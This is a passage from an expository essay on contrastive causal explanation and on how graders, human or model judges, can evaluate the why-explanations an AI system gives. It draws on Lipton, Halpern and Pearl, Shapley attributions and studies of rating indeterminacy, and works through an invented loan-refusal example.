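|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith has paresis, Jones doesn't | Smith's syphilis; Jones had none | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Smith has paresis, Jones doesn't | Smith's syphilis; Jones had it too | No | No | Yes | No |
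| Famine in India, not in Egypt | No food reserves in India; none in Egypt either | No | No | Yes | No |
| Monash, not Oxford | Invitation from Monash only | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Monash, not Oxford | Invitation from Monash; Oxford sent one too | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Monash, not Oxford | Friends at Monash; friends at Oxford too | No | Yes | No | No |

Only Lipton's condition gives the right verdict in every row. Lipton chose most of these cases to show what was wrong with the other accounts, so this isn't an independent test. But the cases are ordinary, and a grader could easily make the same mistakes. For example, a grader who checks only that Smith had syphilis and that syphilis causes paresis will pass an explanation that doesn't answer the question.

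The grader therefore has to look at the foil as well as the fact. Gijsbers argues that the question about Smith and Jones contains two questions, why Smith got paresis and why Jones didn't. We answer both with the same general claim about syphilis, applied once to each man. An explanation that mentions only Smith leaves the reader to assume that Jones was different, and the grader should check that he was.

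### Why a foil makes the test possible

Lipton thinks a question about Smith alone often underlies a question about Smith and Jones: what would have been different about Smith's past if he hadn't got paresis? Questions like this are hard to answer because an event can fail to happen in so many ways. If Johnson had lost the race, it might have been because he had trained less, or because any one of the other runners had been faster. The question doesn't specify which of these possibilities to consider.

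A specific foil narrows down the alternative, so that we consider Johnson losing to Christie in particular. It also holds fixed whatever the fact and the foil have in common. With the Indian famine, comparing this year with other years holds the lack of reserves fixed, while comparing India with other countries that had a drought holds the drought fixed. We don't need to know everything the two cases share to hold it fixed.

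This is also why a longer explanation can be less useful. Lipton imagines that his car is belching black smoke and that God gives him a full explanation, including scientific laws, which entails that the car must smoke. Many of the causes in it also make the car run normally, and removing one of those might stop the engine altogether. An explanation of why the car is smoking *rather than running normally* is more likely to lead him to the fault. Similarly, an account of why the mercury in a thermometer rose may explain why it didn't fall but only assume that the glass didn't break. A grader shouldn't give an explanation credit for answering a contrast just because it is long or technical.

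### What the difference condition leaves open

Lipton says that the condition is too simple as it stands, and lists five questions that a fuller account would have to answer:

- How broadly may we describe a cause when we ask whether the foil has one of the same type?
- What counts as the counterpart of a cause? Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that has nothing to do with why he chose Monash over Oxford.
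- What if there is no second case to compare? A rise in temperature explains why mercury rose rather than fell, but there may be no other thermometer in which it fell. A particle may swerve because it passed through a field, when the foil is just the straight path it would otherwise have taken.
- Is it enough that the counterpart is missing, or must it also be something that would have caused the foil?
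- What should we do when there are several differences, which may work together or against each other?

The answer to the first question can change a grade. Last year Ana had a debt of 1, and now she has a debt of 5. If the type of cause is "having debt", it was present last year too, so it can't explain why the lender refused her this time. If the type is "having a debt of more than 4", it wasn't present last year, so it can explain the refusal. The sensible reading of "because of your debt" is that it refers to the amount. A grader who reads it as "because you have debt" will reject a good answer over its wording.

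Lipton's question about the missing comparison case applies most widely of his five, since people often compare an event with something that never happened. Someone who asks why a driver didn't brake may not have any other driver in mind. The grader then has to judge what would have happened without the proposed cause, which requires knowing how the causes work. Lipton suggests adding such a counterfactual element to the difference condition but doesn't develop the idea.

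### Testing explanations of Ana's refusal

Several of these problems disappear in the loan case because the lender's rule is known. The counterpart of each figure in Ana's application is the same figure for whoever she is comparing herself with. The rule also gives the weight of each figure, so we can calculate how much it contributes to the gap between the two scores:

contribution = weight × (Ana's figure now − the figure for the foil)

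Compared with Ben, for example, her credit history contributes 2 × (2 − 5) = −6. Debt has a weight of −2 because it lowers the score.

| Foil | Income | Credit history | Debt | Ana's score minus the foil's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0 | −6 | 0 | −6 |
| Ana last year | 0 | +2 | −8 | −6 |
| Average applicant | −6 | −2 | −2 | −10 |

If Ana is comparing herself with Ben, only credit history passes the test. Her debt lowered her score, and a debt of 3 would have raised it to 10 and got her the loan. But Ben owes the same amount, and the lender approved him. "Your debt is too high" is useful advice for Ana but doesn't answer her question. The best explanation would give both figures, her two years of credit history and Ben's five.

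If she is comparing herself with last year, the answer is her debt, which lowered her score by 8 points. Her longer credit history raised it by 2. If her debt had stayed at 1, she would now score 14. "Your credit history is too short" would pass in a comparison with Ben, but it is wrong here because her history was even shorter when the lender approved her. A grader who checked only whether her history had changed would miss this error, so graders also need to check the direction of a difference.

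Compared with the average applicant's, all three of her figures lower her score, and income lowers it most. Changing only her income to the average would bring her score to 12, and she would get the loan. Changing only her credit history or only her debt to the average would bring it to 8, which isn't enough. Income is therefore the safest answer to accept. Whether to accept the others too depends on how the grader treats cases where applicants differ in several ways at once.

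Suppose an AI system tells Ana that the lender refused her because of her postcode. This explanation fails on all three foils because the rule has no term for postcodes. Ana and Ben may well live in different places, so a grader who looked only for differences might accept the explanation, but the difference condition requires a cause that differs. Income fails against Ben because it is a cause but doesn't differ between them.

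These calculations are simple because the score is a sum. When the effect of one cause depends on another, there may be no single number for each cause's effect, and the grader may need a formal causal model. The rule also solves the problem of the missing comparison case, since it gives a score even for an average applicant who doesn't exist. For a real event, the grader would need good evidence about what would have happened in the imagined case.

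### Can anything explain anything?

Kitcher and Salmon (1997) argue in *Van Fraassen on Explanation* that unless van Fraassen limits the relevance relation, any fact could count as explaining any other. But limits strong enough to prevent this would force him to accept that a theory can have an objective merit beyond fitting what we observe, which he denies.

Cani gives a formal version of the first half. For any two true statements A and B, we can make B the topic, limit the contrast class to B and not-B, and define the relevance relation so that only A bears it to this topic and contrast class. A is then, by definition, the only direct answer to "Why B?" For example, if A is that tea is cheap and B is that a bridge collapsed, then on this account the price of tea explains the collapse.

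*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) answers the astrological version of the objection, in which the stars explain the date of John F. Kennedy's death. Kitcher and Salmon think van Fraassen has no way to reject a request for such an explanation. Lloyd and Anderson quote van Fraassen's statement that "no factor is explanatorily relevant unless it is scientifically relevant". The asker's interests only narrow the set of factors that accepted science allows, so van Fraassen can reject the question before evaluating any answers.

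What science accepts can change. Cani, who defends van Fraassen, sees no problem with counting astral influence as relevant in some context if an astrological theory were accepted there. A grader can't allow this, because an explanation that suits an AI user's belief in astrology is still false if the stars had nothing to do with the event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that scientists sometimes agree that a theory is true but disagree about whether it explains something, and consulting accepted science doesn't settle that disagreement.

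Graders can meet this objection by choosing the relevance relation in advance. If the question is about causes, the price of tea fails as an answer because it didn't cause the collapse, and defining a special relation can't change this. The objection shows why an answer key should specify the kind of reason required, but not that all answers are equally good once it does.

A tower's height normally explains the length of its shadow, and not the other way round. But in a story van Fraassen tells, a nobleman built a tower so high because he had vowed that its shadow would cover a particular terrace every evening. Van Fraassen takes this to show that a shadow can explain a tower in the right context. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that the nobleman's desire for a long shadow explains the height, and the shadow itself does not. The critics seem right about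 the cause, since the desire came before the tower and the shadow came after it. If the question calls for a cause, a grader should accept "because he wanted the shadow to reach the terrace" and reject "because the shadow reaches the terrace".

### How much still depends on context

Stating the contrast also limits how far context can affect a grade. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to 20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, James Woodward and Lauren Ross observe that an explanation can seem to depend on context only because nobody has stated the contrast. Once someone states it, whether a proposed cause accounts for it is arguably an objective matter. They call a theory thoroughly pragmatic if explanation would still depend on context to some extent even then.

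In the loan case, once graders know that Ana is comparing herself with Ben, they should all get −6 for credit history and 0 for everything else, even if they care about different things. A grader who still names Ana's debt has made a mistake or is answering a different question.

Once the foil is clear, the grader still has to decide what kind of reason the asker wants, how finely to describe a cause, and what background knowledge to rely on. In the loan case the rule settles most of this, but there is no published formula for a famine. Graders may agree on the foil and still disagree about the evidence for a cause. Rewording the question won't resolve that disagreement, so they need better evidence.

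### Questions without a foil

The other main objection is that some why-questions have no foil, so a test that depends on one can't apply to them. Shan reviews the dispute between *contrastivists*, who think all scientific explanations are contrastive, and their critics.

Contrastivists start by pointing out that a why-question is ambiguous if it doesn't state a foil. "Why did this sample of copper burn green?" could be about the colour, about the copper burning at all, or about this sample rather than others. Critics reply that someone may want to know what produced the green flame without wondering about yellow ones. A climate scientist may likewise ask why the sea is getting warmer without having an alternative in mind.

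Contrastivists can reply that the foil is then just the fact not happening, so that "Why P?" means "Why P rather than not-P?" Gijsbers defended this reading in 2011 because it allows one theory to cover every why-question. Shan finds it unsatisfactory and cites a later paper in which Gijsbers himself says the move only serves to save the contrastive view. Shan also reports an objection by the philosopher Michael Strevens. If we explain why P happened rather than not-P, we have to explain why not-P didn't happen, but a plain explanation of P doesn't seem to require this.

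Critics of contrastivism need to show how contrastive explanations reduce to plain ones. Shan considers Christopher Hitchcock's attempt the most promising. Hitchcock takes "Why P rather than Q?" to mean "Why P, given that either P or Q happened?" This fits the theatre example, where the question assumes that Lipton went to one of two plays. But Shan doubts that this removes the contrast, since the background assumption now plays the same role as the foil.

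In a later paper, Gijsbers tries to reconcile the two sides by treating a contrastive explanation as part of a larger, plain one that would cover every possible contrast. Shan objects that nobody could give such a complete explanation, so on this view there would be no plain explanations in practice. Shan concludes that neither side has made its case and that we may need a way to describe the partial nature of explanations without using contrasts.

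Both sides can accept that when someone states a foil, an explanation has to address it. Hitchcock's version amounts to the same instruction, since one assumes that either P or Q happened and looks for what favoured P.

Questions that really have no foil need a different answer key. The grader can check whether each stated cause is true and contributed to the event, but can't fail a real cause for not distinguishing the event from an alternative that nobody had in mind. In the copper example, the grader would accept a correct account of what produced the green light, even if it doesn't explain why another metal burns yellow. This key accepts more answers, including obvious ones like the presence of oxygen, unless it also states what the asker already knows or which part of the process they want to understand. Recording that the question had no foil helps prevent later comparisons with scores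 from a test that required one.

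## Choosing among several causes that pass the test

A why-question can still have more than one correct answer after the foil is stated. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives a table of features for the program that classifies arthropods. A bee has six legs, five eyes, compound eyes, a stinger and four wings. A fly has the same legs and eyes, but no stinger and only two wings. If someone asks why the program labelled a picture as a bee rather than a fly, the legs and eyes can't be the answer because the two animals share them, but the stinger and the number of wings are both correct answers.

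Miller accepts "it has four wings instead of two" as a satisfactory answer by itself, although Miller's formal definition includes both differences. In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) set out several versions of the problem in formal logic. They also think someone who asks for the difference between two things could reasonably get all the differences or just one. The grader therefore has to decide which of the causes that pass the test an answer must name.

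### Modelling causes with equations

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables with equations that show how some of them depend on others. Factors outside the model determine the rest. The lender's rule is a small example, with income, credit history and debt as inputs and the decision as the result. To find out what would have happened if a variable had been different, we replace its equation with a fixed value and recalculate whatever depends on it. Researchers call this an *intervention*.

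An *actual cause* is an event that contributed to one particular outcome. The simplest test is to ask whether the outcome would have happened but for that event. Suppose a barn catches fire only if there is both a spark and oxygen:

fire = spark AND oxygen

Without either one there would have been no fire, so both pass the but-for test.

The test fails when two causes are each enough. Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, give the example of a lawn that gets wet from rain and a sprinkler at the same time:

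wet = rain OR sprinkler

The rain and the sprinkler would each have wet the grass without the other, so under the but-for test neither is a cause, which can't be right.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a more careful definition, and Miller uses a later version of it with three conditions:

1. The cause and the outcome both happened.
2. If the cause had been different, and certain other variables had kept their actual values, the outcome would not have happened.
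3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary.

The second condition deals with backup causes. Suppose a sprinkler switches on only when it doesn't rain. If it had not rained, the sprinkler would have come on and the grass would still be wet. But if we take away the rain and keep the sprinkler off, as it actually was, the grass is dry. So the rain is a cause of the wet grass, and the sprinkler, which never ran, is not.

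When the rain and the sprinkler both wet the grass, this version treats the two together as the actual cause and each one as part of it. Other versions let us imagine the sprinkler off even though it was on, which makes the rain a cause in its own right. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* also counts both factors as causes in cases like this. A grader doesn't have to choose a version, since the rain contributed to the wet grass either way.

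The two kinds of case differ in how much an answer has to include. In Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* (2005), two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest. Each match is a cause of the fire, whether one match would have been enough or both were needed. But citing only one match is a reasonable explanation only if one would have been enough.

### Miller's contrastive version

Miller extends this definition to questions with a foil. A contrastive cause is a pair of values for the same variables. The first value helped to cause the fact, and the second would have helped to cause the foil in some other situation that the model allows. The two values must differ, as Lipton's difference condition requires, and the pair must cover as many variables as qualify. For the bee and the fly, the contrastive cause is a stinger instead of no stinger, and four wings instead of two.

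The foil has to be possible under the model. "Octopus" is not a possible answer for the arthropod program, so the definition gives no contrastive cause when "octopus" is the foil.

Miller uses a separate definition for contrasts between objects and between times, because both of the contrasted events happened. An example is "Why did you label this picture a bee but that one a fly?" Doctors who use a diagnostic system may ask this kind of question when they want to see earlier patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses.

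Geibinger and colleagues give explanations one part for the fact, one for the foil and a third for the background the two cases share. If someone asks why one animal is a cat and another is a dog, "it can't fly" doesn't belong among the differences, but it may belong in the background because it separates both animals from crows. A grader can likewise accept shared conditions as background but not as the answer.

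### Why shares of causation can add up to more than 100%

Giving each cause a percentage and requiring the largest may not settle the matter, because the percentages need not add up to 100. Rothman and Greenland (2005) explain why in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*. In their model, a *sufficient cause* is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces a disease, and each condition in the set is a *component cause*. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and the same component can belong to more than one of them.

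They illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 person-years.

| | Doesn't drink alcohol | Drinks alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Suppose smoking and drinking cause all the differences between these rates. If the people who do both had not smoked, their rate would have been 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%. If they had not drunk, their rate would have been 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of the 12, or 67%. These shares add up to 142% because cases that needed both habits are counted twice. On the simplest assumption, 1 of the 12 cases would have happened anyway, 3 needed only smoking, 2 needed only drinking and 6 needed both.

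Such totals have no upper limit. A lamp needs a bulb, wiring, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source, and *The causal pie model* describes this as "500% causality". Rothman and Greenland point out that scientists have wrongly expected the total to be 100%. In the 1970s, a paper from the US National Institutes of Health attributed up to 40% of cancers to workplace exposures. Critics added up the shares for smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that far less than 40% was left. Whether or not the 40% was right, their argument fails because workplace exposures and smoking can both contribute to the same cancer.

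Phenylketonuria is an inherited disease that can cause intellectual disability. A suitable diet prevents the disability, even though people often think of the disease as purely genetic. The disability therefore needs both the gene and an ordinary diet, and each accounts for 100% of the cases. A foil, the case we compare against, can separate the two causes. The gene explains why an affected child differs from a healthy child who eats the same food, while diet explains why the affected child differs from one who has the same gene but was on the special diet.

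Rothman and Greenland make the same point with two farmers and yellow shanks, a trait that certain strains of fowl develop when they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains will think the trait is genetic, because only one strain gets it. A farmer who owns only that strain and feeds some of the birds white corn will attribute it to diet, and both farmers are right about their own birds.

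*Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* constructs shares that add up to 100% by giving weights to classes of sufficient causes instead of to single exposures. In the cancer example, the cases that needed both habits would form their own class. This helps with planning public health programmes, but a grader can't use it to choose between "smoking" and "alcohol" for one of those cases.

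### How people pick out "the" cause

People often single out one cause anyway. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that both lawyers and ordinary speakers pick out abnormal events and deliberate acts, and treat normal conditions as background. Miller describes a similar proposal by Germund Hesslow. If a barn burns down after someone drops a lit cigarette in the hay, most people will accept the cigarette as the explanation. Oxygen, dry hay and the lack of fire sprinklers also contributed, but they are normal for barns.

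An event can be abnormal because it is rare or because it breaks a rule. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe review experiments on both kinds in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017). In one experiment, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk that administrative assistants may take and professors may not. An assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist needs to write down a message but has no pen. Participants tended to say that the professor caused the problem. They were significantly less inclined to say so when the rules allowed both people to take pens.

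Another experiment tested whether the normality of one cause affects how people judge a different one. Participants read about Alex, who flips a coin and rolls two dice at the same time. In one version, Alex wins only if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2, which happens 35 times in 36. In another, the dice must total more than 11, which happens once in 36. In both versions, Alex gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants were significantly less inclined to say that Alex won because of the coin when winning required the unlikely roll. The effect disappeared in versions where either the coin or the dice alone was enough to win.

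Icard and colleagues propose a formula for such judgements:

strength = P(cause absent) × necessity + P(cause present) × sufficiency

Necessity is 1 if Alex would have lost without the cause and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the chance of winning given the cause, when the other factor could have gone either way. For the coin, when Alex needs both and the dice must total more than 2, the strength is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 35/36, or about 0.99. These are the values that the formula gives for each version:

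| What Alex needs | Dice must total | Coin | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin and dice | More than 2 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Coin and dice | More than 11 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| Coin or dice | More than 2 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Coin or dice | More than 11 | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The values for the coin fit the pattern in the experiment. The last two values for the dice involve a new prediction that people should see an abnormal cause as *less* of a cause when either cause is enough. Icard and colleagues tested this in two experiments and found the effect.

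### Is the preference about the cause or about an unstated foil?

On one view, people prefer abnormal causes because they use normal cases as the foil. Hesslow's account, for example, compares a barn that burned with other barns. Those barns also contain oxygen and don't catch fire, so oxygen can't explain the difference. If a barn normally contained no oxygen, a leak that let some in would be a good explanation of a fire there.

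*A Communication-First Account of Explanation* also considers the conversation, but focuses on what the listener knows. Bob sees that Alice has a tan and asks why. He knows that she could have got it by visiting Rome in sunny weather or in some other way, such as at a tanning salon. There are five combinations of whether she was in Rome, whether it was sunny there and whether she went to a salon that would give her a tan. When she answers "because I was in Rome", only two remain. Both include sun in Rome, so Bob learns that it was sunny although Alice didn't mention the weather. The paper derives several effects of norms on causal judgements from exchanges like this, without assuming a preference for abnormal causes.

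Icard and colleagues take the other view, that the preference comes from how people think about causes. They suggest that people imagine alternatives to what happened, and that normal alternatives come to mind more easily. Their best evidence is the reversal in the table. Simply comparing each event with a normal one would not easily explain why an unlikely roll seems like less of a cause when the coin was also enough. But they did not directly test whether people imagine alternatives in this way.

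Other explanations are possible, such as participants hearing "caused the problem" as a question about blame. Kirfel and Lagnado, in *Statistical norm effects in causal cognition*, point out that researchers have often neglected what the people in the stories knew.

Neither view implies that oxygen didn't contribute to the fire. Icard and colleagues offer their formula as an account of how people judge causal strength, not of what it is. A grader can therefore deal with much of the problem by stating the foil. If the receptionist compares today with a day when everyone followed the rules, only the professor's action differs. If she compares it with a day when nobody took a pen, both actions differ. A grader who still insists on the professor's action as the answer in the second case is adding a preference that isn't in the question.

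Such preferences can depend on a grader's values. Icard and colleagues describe a study of abortion and euthanasia in which participants with opposing moral views also disagreed about what the people involved had caused.

### Sharing out credit with a formula

Lee and colleagues offer a way to calculate how much each cause contributed. They first write the question as a *why-query*, Why(y | e; X), where y is the outcome, e is everything observed about the case and X is the set of possible causes. The basic query compares the case with others drawn at random from the population, much as Ana might compare herself with every other applicant. It has no term for a foil.

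The *natural total effect* of a set of variables Z is the actual outcome minus the outcome if those variables had taken the values they have in a comparison case:

NTE(Z) = Y(u) − Y with Z set to Z(u′), in u

Here u stands for the background conditions of the actual case and u′ for those of the comparison case. Averaging over many comparison cases gives more weight to common values. Suppose that sparks occur 1% of the time, oxygen is present 99% of the time, and the two are independent. If a fire counts as 1 and no fire as 0, the average effect is 0.99 for the spark, 0.01 for the oxygen and 0.9901 for the two together.

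Lee and colleagues split the joint effect by adding the variables one at a time, recording how much each adds, and averaging over every possible order. Each variable's average is its *counterfactual Shapley value*. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players. The spark adds 0.99 if it comes first and 0.9801 if second, so its value is about 0.985. The oxygen's value is about 0.005.

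The same method applies to the wet lawn. Changing only the rain or only the sprinkler has no effect, because the other still wets the lawn. If each occurs 20% of the time, independently, changing both has an average effect of 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so each cause gets half of that, 0.32.

Lee and colleagues set three requirements for any method that gives each variable a value:

- *Causal admissibility*: a variable gets zero if changing it could not have changed the outcome in any situation consistent with the observations.
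- *Explanatory power*: a variable gets a value other than zero whenever some other admissible method would give it one. This rules out giving everything zero.
- *Normality*: if two models differ only in how unusual a cause is, the cause gets a higher value where it is more unusual.

Lee and colleagues illustrate the first requirement with a month in which shark attacks, ice cream sales and profits from ice cream are all high. The attacks rise and fall with sales but have no effect on profits. A widely used method based on correlations gives the attacks a value of 1/4, while an admissible method must give them zero. They prove that their own values meet all three requirements, although for explanatory power they prove only a weaker version that allows rare exceptions where positive and negative effects cancel out.

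The normality requirement doesn't always match people's judgements. If the chance of rain falls from 20% to 10%, the value for rain as a cause of the wet lawn rises from 0.32 to 0.36. But experiments by Icard and colleagues suggest that people would see the rain as less of a cause, because the sprinkler was also enough to wet the lawn. So the requirement suits cases like the spark and oxygen better than cases with two sufficient causes.

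The larger practical problem is that the values depend on a causal model. Lee and colleagues prove that observational data alone give no information about these values when all the variables are yes-or-no. A grader can't work them out from a table of past fires without knowing or assuming how the causes work.

In the invented loan case, the model is the lender's rule. When Ana compares herself with the average applicant, that applicant can be the only comparison case. As before, she would have got the loan with the average income alone, or with the average credit history and debt together, though neither of those two would have been enough alone. Averaging over the six possible orders of the three factors gives income 2/3 of the credit, and credit history and debt 1/6 each. These figures show that income matters most, but not how large a factor's share must be before an answer has to mention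 that factor.

### What to do without a causal model

Graders seldom have equations for real events, but they can ask similar questions in words. They can first ask whether the fact would still have been true without the proposed cause. If it wouldn't, the cause passes. If it would, the grader should ask what else would have caused it. Another cause that was already acting, like the sprinkler running in the rain, doesn't count against the proposed cause. A backup that was never triggered doesn't either, but an explanation shouldn't name the backup as a cause.

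The philosopher J. L. Mackie's definition of a cause is useful when the result could have happened without the cause in question. *Assessing causality in epidemiology* explains that a cause in Mackie's sense is not enough to produce the result alone, but is a necessary part of a combination that is enough. Other combinations may also produce the result. For example, a dropped cigarette can't burn down a barn without hay and oxygen, and barns can burn down without a cigarette, but this cigarette was a necessary part of the combination that burned down this barn. The grader should also check that the whole combination was present and produced the result.

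If the evidence is thin, an AI system may answer with a list, such as "either two arsonists, or lightning, or an unattended campfire". The second part of *Causes and Explanations* doesn't allow "either A or B" as an explanation, although Halpern and Pearl admit that people sensibly talk this way when they don't know which cause is the real one. They suggest using a single variable for what the possibilities have in common. For example, "someone dropped a lit match" can explain a fire even if nobody knows which of two arsonists did it. A grader can accept an answer like that, and record a list of unrelated possibilities as uncertainty rather than an explanation.

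### How closely language models match human judgements

A language model could help apply these tests, but its judgements may differ from people's. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave more than 20 models the 11 tasks that 48 New York University undergraduates had done in an earlier study. Each task described two independent causes of one effect and asked for a probability from 0 to 100. The descriptions didn't say how common or how strong the causes were, so there was no single correct answer. The models' answers correlated with the students' at up to about .85. Asking the models to reason step by step helped those that had matched people less well.

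The remaining differences were systematic. Once we know that an effect occurred, learning that one cause was present should make the other cause less likely. People lowered their estimates by only about 10 points, while most models lowered theirs by much more. Even when people knew nothing about the effect, they let the presence of one cause change their estimate of the other, a mistake most models avoided. Most models treated the stated causes as close to sufficient, whereas people seemed to allow for unstated ones. This makes the models more consistent, but it could be a weakness when they judge real events, whose descriptions rarely include every cause.

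Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, tested models on a task closer to grading. They built a set of 1,093 short stories, each with a question such as whether Kate's failure to oil a machine caused it to break down. The correct answer was the one most people had given in earlier experiments, and rewritten versions of those stories kept the original answer. Nine models answered correctly 55% to 65% of the time, while always answering "yes" would have scored 54%. The models scored 65% to 72% when a procedure made them consider norms, intentions, timing and whether each cause was necessary or sufficient.

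Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged 66%. Human scores are low partly because the scoring treats a 51–49 split among the original participants the same as a unanimous answer. The gains from the procedure may be somewhat inflated, because Zhang and colleagues used its decision rules to check the answers to the rewritten stories. They also found gains on the original 187 questions, where GPT-4 went from 67% to 76%. All nine models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

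Results also vary with the type of task. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) gave models lists of health cases and asked them to judge whether one thing caused another. The answers varied widely between models, and the study concludes that they don't reliably apply the principle that a cause should change how often its effect occurs. A model that agrees with people about stories may therefore misread data. Even a model that always agreed with the majority might miss some of the causes that contributed.

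### Required, optional and excluded causes

The answer key can sort possible causes by asking what would have happened if they had been as they were in the foil.

| In the key | Test | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Required | If this cause alone had been as it was in the foil, and no unused backup had stepped in, the foil would have happened | The cigarette, compared with an ordinary day in the same barn; Ana's income, compared with the average applicant's |
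| Optional | Changing this cause alone would not have been enough, but it belongs to a smallest group of changes that would have been | Rain and the sprinkler, compared with a dry day; the bee's stinger and wings; Ana's credit history and debt |
| Excluded | The claim is false, the condition is the same in both cases, or it belongs to no such group | Oxygen in the barn; the bee's six legs; Ana's postcode |

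If no cause is required, as with the wet lawn, the answer must name at least one of the optional ones. The same rule applies to the bee. Either its wing count or its stinger is enough to rule out a fly, but both would have to change for the program to answer "fly", because a picture with two wings and a stinger would match nothing in its table.

This version of the key is for questions that ask for a full account. A car crash may differ from an uneventful drive in a dozen ways, all needed for the crash, and hardly any answer would list them all. If the question asks only for a cause, an answer needs to give just one of the required causes. An answer may mention an excluded condition as background if the condition is true, but it may not present that condition as what made the difference.

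If a question asks for "the main cause", the answer key has to define "main", for instance as the cause with the largest calculated share or the one that involved breaking a rule. Otherwise, one grader may choose the professor who took a pen against the rules, while another sees no reason to prefer the professor to the assistant.

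## Collecting grades from people and from model judges

Once there is an answer key, people or model judges can grade the explanations. The grading form should have a separate field for each judgement that goes into the grade. A single mark out of five doesn't record which question each grader had in mind, and anyone who later compares the grades needs to know that.

### The grading form

Suppose Ana, the refused applicant, asks "Why did you refuse me?" and an AI system answers, "Your debt is too high." A completed form might look like this.

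| Field | What the grader enters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Foil | The foil they think Ana intends, and any others the question allows | Ben; possibly Ana last year |
| Truth | For each cause: true, false or can't tell | True: she owes 5, and debt lowers her score |
| Difference | For each true cause and each foil: whether it accounts for the fact rather than the foil | Ben: no, he owes the same. Last year: yes, she owed 1 |
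| Verdict | Every verdict they find reasonable, and the foil it belongs to | Not acceptable (Ben); acceptable (last year) |

The grader fills in the foil after reading the question and the conversation around it, but before seeing the explanation. If the question states the foil, the grader copies it, and a wrong entry shows that they misread the question.

Each cause in an explanation needs its own row. A "can't tell" option lets graders avoid guessing when they don't know whether a claim is true. If a cause is false, the grader can skip its difference field.

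The verdict needs its own field because it doesn't always follow from the others. If Ana is comparing herself with the average applicant, "your credit history is short" is true and explains part of the gap. But it leaves out her income, which the answer key requires, so the grader should reject it as a full explanation.

### Why the foil comes first

If the grader reads the explanation first, the difference field no longer tests anything, because the grader thinks of a foil that fits the explanation. For example, they see "Your debt is too high", notice that Ana's debt has gone up since last year, and enter last year as the foil, so the explanation passes. If another system cites her short credit history, the grader thinks of Ben, and that explanation passes too. If a third cites her income, the grader thinks of the average applicant. Only an explanation with a false claim, such as one about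 her postcode, would still fail.

Graders may do this without noticing, and it makes the records misleading. If ten graders all enter "last year" after reading about Ana's debt, they seem to agree about what she meant, but they may only have found the same way to make sense of the answer. And if they choose a new foil for each system's answer, nobody can compare the scores, because the systems have in effect answered different questions.

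Software can prevent this by showing the question, saving the foil, and only then showing the explanation. When someone grades several explanations of the same event, they should enter the foil once, before the first one, and keep it for the rest. A grader who thinks of another foil later can put it in a comment, but it shouldn't change the grade. (Having graders review their own answers is a separate step, for after they have finished.)

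With a model judge, the evaluator has to send the question alone, save the foil the model gives, and then send the explanation in a second request. Putting the foil field at the top of the form isn't enough, because the model processes the whole prompt, including the explanation, before it writes anything.

### One verdict or several

Most grading forms use *forced choice*, where the grader must pick exactly one option. On the form above, the grader instead selects every option they consider reasonable, called a *response set*. The two formats can give very different results unless only one option is ever reasonable, in which case they give the same information.

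Suppose graders have to say whether an explanation is acceptable. Twenty per cent of them think only Yes is reasonable, 20% think only No is, and 60% think both are. Under forced choice, the last group has to pick one. If they pick Yes nine times in ten, the share of all graders who say Yes is

20% + 0.9 × 60% = 74%

If they pick Yes only one time in ten, it is

20% + 0.1 × 60% = 26%

The majority reverses between the two cases even though the graders' views are the same. A small change in the instructions, such as "if in doubt, reject", could cause this. With response sets, 80% of graders include Yes and 80% include No, regardless of how they would have broken the tie.

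Different groups of graders can also produce the same result. A result of 74% Yes could come from these graders, or from a group in which 74% accept only Yes and 26% accept only No. Collecting more forced choices would measure the 74% more precisely but wouldn't show which group produced it.

A form can still limit graders to one choice if it has an option for every situation. For example, it could offer Yes, No and "Depends on the foil", with an instruction to always choose the third when both Yes and No are reasonable. Without that instruction, some graders would choose "Depends on the foil" for any explanation they were unsure about.

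### How forced choice can lead to the wrong judge

Before using a model as a grader, evaluators usually check its grades against people's. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied what happens to this check when several ratings of an item are reasonable. They separate three reasons why people's ratings of an item vary. People interpret the item differently, they make errors, and forced choice makes those who accept several options pick one. In symbols,

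O = F × E × θ

Here θ is the share of people who would settle on each response set if they rated carefully. E is a table of error rates, each the chance that someone who holds one response set records another. F is the chance that someone with a particular response set picks each option when they can pick only one. O is the resulting share of people who choose each option under forced choice.

In the example, θ is 20% only Yes, 20% only No and 60% both. Suppose one in ten of the people who would accept both verdicts overlooks the case for No and records only Yes. The recorded shares become 26% only Yes, 20% only No and 54% both. If the people who recorded both pick Yes one time in ten, 31.4% of all graders say Yes, compared with 26% if nobody makes an error. In this made-up case, the errors move the result by about 5 points, while how people choose between two reasonable verdicts can move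 it by 48.

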